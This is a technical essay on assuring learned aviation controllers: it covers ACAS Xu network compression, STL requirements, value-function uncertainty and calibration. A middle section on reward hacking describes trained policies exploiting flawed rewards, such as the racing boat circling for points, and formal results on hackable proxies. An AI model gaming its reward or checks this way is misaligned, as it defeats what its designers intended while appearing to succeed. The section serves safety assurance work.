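Even accurate scores can give the wrong advice, because the two best actions often have similar scores and a small error can swap them. If the table has 5.00 for a weak left turn and 4.90 for a weak right, and the network outputs 4.92 and 4.96, both errors are below 0.1 but the advice is reversed. Networks trained on plain squared error reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advice. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best action's score or raised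 another's, and the share rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of all states.

Some of these differences were improvements. In one simulated encounter, the network turned the aircraft the opposite way from the table and avoided a near mid-air collision. Julian and colleagues attributed this to smoother behaviour between the table's grid points. Across 1.5 million simulated encounters, there were 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 with the network and 1.55 with the table.

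A later set of 45 small networks ran much faster but at first did worse than the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 against 1.47. Two changes to the training lowered the rate to 1.45. One of them corrected the reference. The installed system adjusts the table's scores with extra costs before it selects an action, for instance to keep strong turns from ending too early. The networks had learned the best actions without those costs, so they were copying a policy that the installed system does not use.

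Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove the remaining disagreement between the network and the table. They run the finished network on every state in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In operation, the software checks this store first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. They built this for two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal avoidance and one for vertical. The network alone matched 99.65 per cent of the table for the horizontal system and 97.77 per cent for the vertical one. For the horizontal system, that leaves roughly 7,500 of 2.15 million states to store. They train and test on the same data, which is normally a bad mistake but does no harm here because the network never has to handle a state outside the table.

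The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to bound how much worse a network may do on new inputs. For this design the bound is zero, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it meets the requirement. Their argument holds for the grid, but they go too far when they write that the system has met "every possible scenario" and will therefore be accurate in real-world use. Real positions fall between grid points, and the software rounds them to the nearest one. If the horizontal grid's 41 values for the direction to the intruder are evenly spaced, they lie 9 degrees apart. Rounding can then shift an intruder 10,000 ft away by almost 800 ft sideways, while a near mid-air collision is a separation of less than 500 ft. Both aircraft in the system also fly at a constant 200 ft per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range would need about 1.2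 billion states per network instead of 53,792.

### What a faithful copy leaves open

Agreement with the table shows that compression did no damage, but not that the table's advice is good. The quality of the advice depends on the model of how aircraft move and on the costs the designers chose. One known fault in an early version was that it too often interrupted a turn with "clear of conflict" before the danger was over, and Julian and colleagues had to switch to a revised table. A perfect copy of the early version would have had the same fault.

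The aircraft's motion needs a separate check. Most earlier verification work looked at single outputs, such as whether the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. That property sensibly accepts a turn in either direction, but it covers only one command. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whole encounters. They started from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any normal starting position leads there. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to commands and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

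Bak and Tran found collisions within a minute of computing. In the most worrying one, the intruder comes up from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of its path, and the networks turn the aircraft back into that path. In another, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version with rounded inputs, and only in narrow speed conditions. One proof covers aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, and another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 ft per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

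These results also point to a weakness in the usual risk score, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can prevent many collisions, cause a few new ones and still get a good score. Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table, so it is unclear whether the table would have led to the same turn.

Copying a table is a familiar problem for regulators. The work programme of *WG-114*, the artificial intelligence group at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, lists a draft general machine-learning standard due on 31 December 2026 and a separate analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning due six months later. EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.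 EASA (2026) has since added reinforcement learning to its draft guidance, which was open for comment until August. Approval will therefore probably be easier for an engineer who can turn a control problem into a copying problem.

### The optimal value

The table contains a better measure than the rate of agreement. The highest score in a state is the optimal value V\*(s), the expected return from there under the best possible policy. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the average loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that hitting the maintenance vehicle gives a reward of −100, everything else gives 0, and this is the last moment to turn. Left and right then both have a loss of 0 and straight on has a loss of 100, a ranking that the distance between commands failed to give.

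Over a whole run the losses add up. It follows from the definitions that

V\*(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where the sum runs over the states and actions that the policy π itself produces. Two per cent disagreement with the table may cost almost nothing if it happens where two actions are nearly tied. It may also cost an aircraft, if it happens in the last seconds before a collision. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two.

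Computing Q\* requires solving the whole problem first, which is feasible for seven variables and a known model but not for a policy that works from camera images. A learned estimate of Q\* is easier to obtain but has its own errors, which the next section covers. The optimal value can also be misleading because the best available action may still be a bad one. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. If no action could have prevented the collision, the loss was zero even though the aircraft collided. The top claim of an assurance case is about collisions, so a zero loss wouldn't support it.

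### The reward, and how policies exploit it

The reward is readily available because the training software records it at every step, but it is poor evidence of correct behavior because the policy was trained to increase it. Clark and Amodei reported a well-known example in 2016, in which a boat trained on points in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is usually called reward hacking. Asaadi and colleagues mentioned it in the paper on the camera network as a particular risk of components trained by reinforcement learning.

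Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward used in training, the proxy, and let J₂(π) be its expected return under the true reward, which represents what people want. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

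J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ looks like progress and does harm. In their example a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, since no choice of rooms raises the robot's pay and lowers the owner's total. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two.

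Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects each one, so any mismatch in the relative values the two rewards give to events allows some adjustment that raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose events A and B each have a true reward of 1, but the proxy gives 1 for A and 0.8 for B. An adjustment that brings one more A and 1.1 fewer B changes the proxy return by 1 − 0.88 = +0.12 and the true return by 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

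The theorem is about rankings of policies, so a single frozen policy may still be perfectly good. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases the true return rose along with the proxy for a long time and then collapsed suddenly, so a good record early in training is weak reassurance. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment, which seems right for hand-written rewards too.

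Later work has mostly tried to make the definition more usable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition rules out almost every proxy, and calls for a threshold of true reward below which a policy counts as having hacked. An assurance case needs such a threshold anyway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee. Under its assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the best policy under that reward and a reference policy. This is useful when a trusted reference policy exists, but it only compares the two policies, so the new one could be no worse than the reference and still be too dangerous.

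*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the argument to world models. It shows that when the reward is correct but the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, large sets of policies nearly always contain one that looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues had proved that a useful unhackable proxy reward always exists (the 2026 paper adds a minor condition that they had missed), but there is no such guarantee for wrong models. An engineer who uses a simulator to choose among five finished policies may therefore choose badly even with a perfect reward. The paper does derive a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead one can plan before the model may misrank policies by more than a chosen margin. The ACAS Xu table is vulnerable to the same problem, since dynamic programming finds whatever policy is best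 in the model, even if it is only good because the model is wrong.

Even when the reward is correct and the average return is known almost exactly, that average can fail to show whether a controller is safe. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, uses a common type of reward that adds up scores for route-keeping, separation between aircraft and smoothness of commands. Suppose that such a reward deducts 1,000 points from any run with a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft come too close. Controller A scores 92 points for route and smoothness and never loses separation. Controller B scores 97 but loses separation in one run out of 200, which lowers its average by 5 points. Both therefore have an expected return of 92. A million simulated runs would give an engineer B's average return to within about 0.15 points, and would include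 about 5,000 losses of separation. More runs would estimate the average more precisely but would not distinguish A from B, whereas counting losses of separation would distinguish them in an afternoon.

### Whole runs and written requirements

The remaining substitute for a known right action is a count of successful runs. The engineer writes down what a run has to achieve, lets the policy complete the run, and checks the record to see whether it succeeded. It doesn't matter whether the aircraft passed the parked vehicle on the left or the right.

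Ordinary sentences are often too vague to define what counts as correct. For example, "The aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline 99.9 per cent of the time" could be true even if the aircraft broke the limit in every run. A three-minute run with ten measurements per second has 1,800 measurements, and 0.1 per cent of 1,800 is 1.8, so one measurement in each run could be outside the limit.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for saying such things exactly. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits it to Maler and Nickovic, who published it in 2004. A formula starts from conditions on measured quantities, such as 2 − |CTE| ≥ 0, where CTE is again the cross-track error. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with words for time: "always", "eventually" and "until", each with an interval in seconds. For example,

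always[0, 60] (2 − |CTE| ≥ 0)

means that the aircraft stays within 2 m for the whole of the first minute.

Each formula also has a score, called its robustness, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies it. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the basic rules. A condition f(x) ≥ μ scores f(x) − μ. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" works like a chain of "ands", so it takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a positive score implies that the run meets the requirement, and its size shows the margin. If the aircraft's largest deviation is 1.4 m, the formula above scores 0.6. If the largest deviation is 2.3 m, it scores −0.3.

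For the parked vehicle one might write

always[0, 10] (distance to vehicle ≥ 1 m) and eventually[0, 10] (aircraft is at least 5 m past the vehicle)

A run that passes the vehicle on either side with 2.2 m of clearance and ends 8 m past it exceeds the first requirement by 1.2 m and the second by 3 m, so it scores 1.2, the smaller margin. An aircraft that drives into the vehicle and stops there misses the first requirement by 1 m and the second by at least 5 m, so it scores −5 or lower. The second requirement is needed because an aircraft that never moves would meet the first.

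The score depends only on the worst moment, so a run that touches 1.9 m once scores the same as one that stays there for a minute. When a formula combines different quantities, "and" compares their raw numbers, so a margin of 0.6 m counts as larger than a margin of 0.5 knots even though the units aren't comparable. Dividing each margin by its largest acceptable value helps. The pass or fail verdict, which is what an assurance claim normally needs, doesn't have this problem.

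A precise formula may also fail to express the intended requirement. The human experiments discussed in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) suggest that people don't find temporal logic naturally readable and that experts overestimate how readable it is. For example, "If the aircraft drifts beyond 1 m, it returns to within 0.5 m in 5 seconds" is a reasonable requirement, but a run that stays 0.9 m off throughout satisfies it without ever returning. Somebody has to notice this and decide whether it is acceptable.

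Finding rare failures by judging whole runs also takes a great many runs, because each run yields only one verdict, whereas the camera network yielded an error for every picture. The section on testing covers how many runs are needed. A failed run doesn't identify the command that caused the failure, and the verdicts apply only to the starting conditions and disturbances that the engineer tried.

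### Are labels any better?

In defence of reinforcement learning, supervised labels are proxies too. The survey that put the centreline 0.2 m too far to the left made the label for every picture wrong, and nobody could see this in the test errors. Even an exact distance is only a proxy for the airport's goal of keeping aircraft on the runway.

This is true as far as it goes, but a wrong label does limited damage. For any picture,

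|estimate − true distance| ≤ |estimate − label| + |label − true distance|

so a network that matches its labels to within 0.3 m, with labels that are right to within 0.2 m, is never more than 0.5 m out. Returns have no comparable inequality. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

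The other difference is that a camera network that doesn't steer the aircraft has no influence over which images it receives. If the labels are wrong on one stretch of runway, it receives images of that stretch only as often as the aircraft happens to taxi there. Training on a flawed reward, however, moves a policy towards the states where the flaw increases its reward, because training reinforces the actions that led there, which is how the boat found its power-ups. The two cases become more similar once the camera network steers the aircraft, because its errors then affect which images it receives next, but its training still doesn't reward it for reaching places where the labels are wrong.

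Written requirements are also proxies. "Within 2 m" stands in for "doesn't leave the runway". They are safer than the reward for judging correctness, mainly because training hasn't optimised against them, but this advantage can shrink. A team that repeatedly trains a policy, checks the requirement and adjusts the reward is optimising against the requirement by hand. Building the reward from the STL formula itself, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* does, narrows the gap between what the policy learns and what the engineer checks, but any mistake in the formula then affects both the training and the check.

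### A procedure

A learned steering policy for the taxiing aircraft can serve as the example.

1. **State the task and its limits in plain words.** EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking what the system is for, which actions it influences, where its operating limits lie and what nobody should use it for. Here the policy steers one type of aircraft from the runway exit to a holding point, in daylight, with winds up to 15 knots.

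2. **Write a requirement for a whole run, and include finishing the job.** The vehicle that Imrie and colleagues use as their example has to reach its goal and avoid collisions, and either half would be too easy alone. For the aircraft: |CTE| < 2 m until it reaches the holding point, which it must do within 180 seconds.

3. **Measure it independently of the policy.** The position should come from the simulator or a surveyed instrument. If it comes from the camera that the policy steers by, a camera error will hide the very drift it causes.

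4. **Try the formula on runs whose verdict is obvious.** These should include a good run, a run that leaves the runway, a near miss and an aircraft that never moves. It's worth asking pilots to judge the same runs without seeing the formula. Where they disagree with it, the formula is often the part that needs changing.

5. **Look for a trusted controller.** If there is one, agreement with it is a useful additional claim, and it can be checked state by state. The assurance case then needs separate support for that controller's model, its costs and its behaviour between grid points. If there isn't one, an expert's commands can help to pick out runs for review, but they shouldn't serve as labels.

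6. **Search for runs with a high reward that fail the requirement.** Each one is a flaw in the reward, and the designers can fix it before training again. The reward itself stays out of the top claim.

7. **Fix the probability and the operating distribution before the final test.** For example, at least 99.9 per cent of runs must meet the requirement, with starting positions and winds drawn from a stated distribution. Some scenarios should stay locked away until the policy is frozen, so that nobody has had the chance to tune the policy to them.

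## Estimating the uncertainty of predicted long-run outcomes

Judging whole runs gives a success rate for the policy, but an engineer may also want a prediction for one situation. Suppose the learned policy is steering the taxiing aircraft and a gust has pushed it 1.2 m to the left. The engineer can use a value function to estimate the probability that the aircraft will finish the run inside its limits. If the reward is 1 at the end of a run that meets the requirement and 0 at all other times, with no discounting (γ = 1), the expected return from the present state equals this probability. It is therefore an assurance measure for that state.

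A network that predicts this value outputs a single number, as the camera network does. But the regression methods used for the camera network start from a list of errors, and the usual way of training a value network doesn't produce one.

### Targets that contain the network's own guess

The return from one step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation,

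Qπ(s, a) = E[R + γQπ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into a training method. For each recorded step, the target is

y = r + γQ⁻(s′, a′)

and training reduces (y − Q(s, a))². Q⁻ is a slightly older copy of the network that is being trained. Only the reward r is a measurement. If the aircraft earns about 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, a typical value is near 100, so about 99 per cent of the target is the network's own estimate.

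This target changes whenever the algorithm updates the copy, whereas the camera network's labels stayed the same throughout training. For this reason, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) calls value estimation fundamentally harder than regression.

A small training error is therefore weak evidence that the predicted values are accurate. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the data contain only action a, while the policy under evaluation chooses action b in the third state. Suppose that all rewards are zero, γ is 0.7, and the network's arbitrary initial guess for the untried action is 5. Training then gives 3.5 for the second state and 2.45 for the first, with zero error on the recorded steps. If the initial guess had been −5, the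 values would be −3.5 and −2.45 and the error would again be zero, so the data give no reason to prefer either set of values.

If the policy is frozen, the engineer can avoid this problem by running it to the end from many starting states, recording the returns and training the network on them. This is ordinary regression with noisy but fixed labels. Designers prefer TD learning during training because it can use fragments of runs and keep up with a changing policy. Neither advantage matters much when the policy is frozen and a simulated run takes three minutes at most, so complete returns are usually the better choice for assurance.

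### How errors grow and how they hide

Suppose that a fault in the reward calculation makes every target 0.1 too high. The network learns the excess, and the next target then contains it as well. The final excess e satisfies

e = 0.1 + 0.99e

so e = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An engineer who checked single steps would see a discrepancy of 0.1 and might well ignore it.

A constant bias can also change which action looks best, because it accumulates over more steps in long runs than in short ones. The same bias adds about 0.96 to the value of an action followed by 10 steps and about 6.3 to the value of one followed by 100 steps. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, prove a closely related result, that adding a constant b to every next-state estimate raises a value by at most bγ/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 here, and can alter the gap between two actions.

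Another bias comes from choosing the best of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and their estimates q₁ and q₂ have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate is

max(q₁, q₂) = (q₁ + q₂)/2 + |q₁ − q₂|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference q₁ − q₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages about 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. The larger estimate is therefore 0.56 too high on average, even though neither estimate is biased. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the error would grow to about 56.

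The target for a frozen policy contains no maximum over actions, because a′ is the action the policy chooses. But training pushed the policy towards actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates were high by chance. The critic, which is the value network left over from training, therefore tends to overestimate the value of the actions the policy takes. This is a good reason to fit a new value network after freezing the policy.

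Many algorithms counter the optimism by training several critics and using the lowest estimate in the target, but this can overcorrect. With ten independent estimates, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated bus line, where the controller decides how long each bus waits at a stop. They trained ten critics in each of three runs and compared the predictions with returns from eight fresh simulated days per model. The average error was −673.5 when the target used the lowest estimate and +16.3 when it used the mean, and the buses also ran better with the mean. Positive and negative errors cancel in such an average, so individual predictions may still have been inaccurate.

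Suppose an ensemble of five value networks, all trained on the same task, estimates the value of the next state as 32, 37, 41, 46 and 54. The true value is 30, and the reward is 1. If each network uses its own estimate in its target, the targets range from 32.7 to 54.5, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If all five use the average estimate of 42, every target is 42.6, and networks that fit it exactly will agree with each other while being about 12 too high. The average error is the same with separate targets, but their spread gives some sign of it.

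### Ensembles of value networks

Disagreement within an ensemble is the most common estimate of epistemic uncertainty in a value. For K networks with an average prediction m(s, a), the usual measure is the standard deviation

U(s, a) = √( (1/K) Σ (Qₖ(s, a) − m(s, a))² )

The networks start from different random parameters. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but some of the initial differences remain where data are scarce. U represents only epistemic uncertainty. Each network predicts an average, so all five could give the same success probability of 0.9 and one run in ten would still fail.

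The method assumes that the random differences remaining between the trained networks are about as large as the real uncertainty, but nothing guarantees this. If no network of the chosen size can represent a sudden drop in value at the runway's edge, all of them will smooth it over in much the same way, and their predictions there will be similar even though they are wrong.

Sharing targets was common practice when Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed, in *Why So Pessimistic?*, that it can turn a deduction for uncertainty into a bonus. They studied algorithms that learn from recorded data and try to be cautious by using the ensemble mean minus one standard deviation. For very wide networks, they derived the resulting estimate in closed form. With independent targets, the algorithm passes each network's deviation through all the steps before taking the standard deviation, so the deduction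 can never be negative. With shared targets, it takes the standard deviation first and then passes it through the steps using weights that can be negative, so the deduction can become negative and raise the estimate. In 221 of 1,000 randomly generated toy problems, the supposedly cautious estimate was higher than the plain average for at least one state and action.

They also compared the two designs on a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. Shared targets failed completely. With 64 independent networks, the robot scored 72.6 on one of the largest mazes, against 39.6 for the best earlier method. These scores show that disagreement among independent networks helps in choosing actions, but an assurance measure also needs the disagreement to be the right size, which the scores don't measure.

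Practice since then has been mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) still trains all ensemble members on a shared target, the lowest of their estimates, and reports excellent benchmark returns. A shared target can evidently produce a good policy, so a high return is not evidence that the ensemble's disagreement accurately estimates its error.

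The theory has moved too. Zanger and colleagues point out that the formulas for the variance of supervised ensembles don't carry over to networks that learn from their own estimates. Their alternative starts with a fixed random network g and the invented reward

g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

Substituting this into the Bellman equation shows that g is exactly the value function for the invented reward. A second network is then trained by TD learning to predict that value from the available data, and its squared distance from g measures how much the data leave undetermined. For infinitely wide networks, this distance is provably equivalent to the variance of an ensemble with independent members. The method restores a reference value, but only for an invented problem. It can expose gaps in the data, but not a mistake in the real reward or incorrect physics in the simulator.

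### Distributions of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole spread of returns instead of the average. In the quantile version, the network outputs m numbers θ₁ to θₘ for each state, and θᵢ should be the return that a share τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2m of runs falls below. As Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, write it, each update for a recorded step is in effect

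θᵢ ← θᵢ + ρ · (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ)

where ρ is the step size and the targets are r + γθⱼ(s′) for all j. The number for the 10 per cent level therefore rises when fewer than 10 per cent of targets lie below it, and falls when more do.

This spread mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as the effect of gusts on a policy that always reacts in the same way. It could help distinguish the two air traffic controllers that both average 92 points, since the dangerous one scores 97 in most runs and −903 in one out of 200. But this requires enough quantiles. With 51 quantiles, the lowest level is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. The dangerous controller fails in only 0.5 per cent of runs, so even a perfectly trained network would output 97 for every quantile and make that controller look better than the safe one. With 200 quantiles, the lowest output would be −903. To show a failure rate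 of one in a thousand, the network needs more than 500 quantiles.

The method also assumes that the data determine the quantiles accurately. The targets contain the network's own quantiles for the next state, and Gan and colleagues note that even in small finite problems, training can settle on the wrong distribution. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the learned quantiles have sampling errors, because the algorithm infers the dynamics and rewards from finite data. Some of the predicted spread may therefore reflect ignorance of the true distribution rather than randomness in the outcomes.

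An ensemble of distributional networks can partly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the calculation. Suppose one network's two quantiles are 40 and 60, and another's are 50 and 70. Each quantile has a variance of 25 across the networks, which is the epistemic part. Averaging each quantile across the networks gives 45 and 65, which have a variance of 100, the aleatoric part. The sum, 125, is the variance of all four numbers together. How well these parts measure the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how accurate the networks are, and the epistemic part does not capture an error that both networks share.

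### Uncertainty Bellman equations

Instead of reading uncertainty off an ensemble, one can calculate how it accumulates along a run. An uncertainty Bellman equation has the form

U(s) = u(s) + γ² E[U(s′)]

where U(s) is the epistemic variance of the value and u(s) is the part that comes from ignorance about the next step. The discount factor appears squared because U is a variance.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives a version of the uncertainty Bellman equation whose solution equals the posterior variance of the value, meaning its variance across all the transition models that are still plausible given the data. The equation's local uncertainty term, u(s), is the total variance of the next state's value minus the average part due to chance. An earlier equation gave only an upper bound on the posterior variance. According to *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values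 for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), the gap between that bound and the posterior variance disappears only if the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero or if the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Overestimating the variance is the safer mistake in an assurance case, but a very loose bound isn't much use.

The proof assumes that a run never returns to the same state and that uncertainty about the transitions in one state is independent of uncertainty about those in another. Adding a clock to the state satisfies the first assumption. The second is doubtful for an aircraft, because an unknown tyre grip affects every metre of the runway. Suppose uncertainty about the transitions adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step and γ is 0.99. If the errors are independent, the total variance is 0.01/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71.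 If one unknown cause produces the same error at every step, the total standard deviation is 10, as in the constant-bias calculation, and assuming independence would underestimate it by a factor of fourteen.

A value network may be wrong in states it never trained on, even when the physics is known exactly. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) therefore argues that the uncertainty estimate has to reflect the network's training data, including the uncertainty in its targets, as well as what is known about the environment. Large problems also need another network to approximate U(s), and Zanger and colleagues list the risk that this network underestimates the bound as an open problem.

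### Models of the dynamics

A Bayesian model of the dynamics assigns a probability to each way the aircraft might respond to a command. *EUBRL* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among these candidates. The engineer can draw several candidates, simulate complete runs of the frozen policy under each, and count how many meet the written requirement. Variation between runs of the same candidate is aleatoric, and variation between the candidates' success rates is epistemic. Because the runs are complete, this estimate needs no self-referential target.

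Patwardhan and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction*, fit Gaussian processes to the change of state and to the reward, then carry more than a thousand sampled states forward at each step. An older method, PILCO, replaces the predicted states with a single normal distribution at each step. This is fast, but if some runs pass the parked maintenance vehicle on the left and others on the right, the fitted distribution peaks at the vehicle, as the distribution fitted to the pilots' commands did.

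An unknown that stays constant during a run has to be sampled once per run, not at every step. Suppose the tyre grip is equally likely to be good or poor, and the policy succeeds in 99.9 per cent of runs with good grip and 90 per cent with poor grip. An engineer who fixes the grip for each run will see both success rates, but redrawing it at every step will mix good and poor grip within each run, and the uncertainty about grip will mostly average out.

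The main assumption is that at least one of the candidate models is close to the real aircraft. A Gaussian process with a smooth covariance function gives almost no probability to a sudden loss of grip on a painted runway marking, so sampling from it will almost never produce one.

### A calibration test for a frozen policy

An engineer can get a noisy reference for the value of a frozen policy in state s by starting the simulator in s, letting the policy finish the run and recording the return. A predicted distribution describes single returns, so the engineer can check it as in regression, by counting how often the return falls inside the predicted interval. The conformal method from the camera network also works, using the differences between predicted and actual returns as the errors, provided that the starting states come from the operating distribution.

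For predicted success probabilities, one run per state is enough to check them. If 5,000 predictions average 0.99, 50 runs should fail, give or take 7. If 90 fail, the predictions are too optimistic. The engineer should also group the states by prediction, since too many failures among states predicted at 0.9 can offset too few among those predicted at 0.999.

An ensemble's standard deviation U is a claim about the average return, so a single return can't test it. The engineer needs n runs from the same state, with average return Ḡ and standard deviation S, and can then compute

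z = (Ḡ − V) / √(U² + S²/n)

where V is the predicted value. If the uncertainties are right, about 95 per cent of the z values should lie between −2 and 2. The number of runs matters a great deal. Suppose V is 60, U is 2, Ḡ is 52 and S is 20. With 16 runs, z is −1.5, which is no cause for concern. With 400 runs and the same averages, z is −3.6, and the stated uncertainty is almost certainly too small.

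The optimal value usually has no such reference, because nobody has the optimal policy to run. The average return of any other policy is only a lower bound on the optimal value, so it can show that an estimate is too low but not that it is too high. The collision-avoidance table was an exception because its designers had a complete model.

Predicted values can also be checked without complete runs. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) group states by predicted value and check whether the average of r + γV(s′) in each group matches the prediction. The true value function passes, but so do some useless ones, such as a network that predicts the average reward divided by 1 − γ for every state. They note that calibration in this sense doesn't guarantee accuracy, and their bound on the value error multiplies the calibration error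 by at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

They also corrected the predictions of a trained value network for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, across eleven policies and twenty random splits of the data. The correction reduced the calibration error to 0.787 times its original value but hardly changed the average squared error on individual steps (1.002 times the original). An assurance case that reported only the calibration error would give too favourable an impression.

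*UNIQ* (2026) rescales an ensemble's disagreement by applying split conformal prediction to the same one-step errors. That may be a sensible way to decide how cautious a learning algorithm should be, but the coverage applies to the next target, not the return, and that target includes the network's own estimate.

### What calibration tests have found

The most thorough test so far gives little support to learned return distributions. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) trained three common distributional algorithms on three simplified Atari games, in 33 training runs, and looked for states in which the network predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions. For example, an action that always returns 10 and one that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same average, but a cautious user would choose the first. If the second returned 12 or 14, there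 would be no trade-off, because it would always be better.

Prasad measured each predicted trade-off as the distance between the two return distributions minus the difference between their averages. He then restarted the game from 49 states per training run, forced each of the two actions, and played 2,000 games to the end after each.

For the quantile algorithm, the returns refuted 84, 84 and 66 per cent of the strongest predictions in the three games. The correlation between predicted and actual trade-offs was close to zero, and the test confirmed none of the 735 predictions. When Prasad shuffled the predictions among the states, the returns refuted 81 per cent of the strongest, compared with 79 per cent before shuffling, so the networks were no better than chance at matching predictions to states. Neither training an ensemble nor recalibrating fixed this.

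A test that confirms nothing may itself be faulty, so Prasad also built a corridor game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average. There the test confirmed 97 per cent of the predictions, and the correlation was 0.92. Distributional networks can therefore learn real risk when it is large and obvious. The three Atari games apparently contain hardly any trade-offs of this kind, so the networks' typical mistake was to predict risk where there was none. Acting cautiously on these predictions sometimes gave significantly worse results than choosing at random.

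Two of Prasad's early tests gave convincing but wrong results. In one, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every supposedly random run had the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. In the other, he used only 200 runs per action, so few that two samples from the same distribution differed enough to seem to confirm two thirds of the predictions. Anyone who restarts a simulator to test an aircraft controller could easily make the same mistakes.

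Prasad's networks learned while their policies were still changing, which may explain part of the failure but probably not all. Gan and colleagues kept the policy fixed and still found that intervals taken directly from learned quantiles were too narrow. One of their test problems had two states and 400 recorded runs of 30 steps, and they repeated each experiment 50 times with 310 test cases. The raw intervals fell short of the 90 per cent coverage target, while their conformal intervals came close to it.

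They study problems with no natural end, where nobody can observe a complete return, so they add up the rewards from k real steps and draw the remainder from the learned distribution. Their coverage guarantee therefore depends partly on the quality of that distribution, through an error term proportional to √(γᵏ). In the two main experiments γ was 0.8, and five real steps cut the term by 43 per cent. With γ = 0.99, five steps would cut it by only 2.5 per cent, so the good coverage may not carry over to long tasks. A taxi run that ends within minutes doesn't need the method, because its complete return can be observed.

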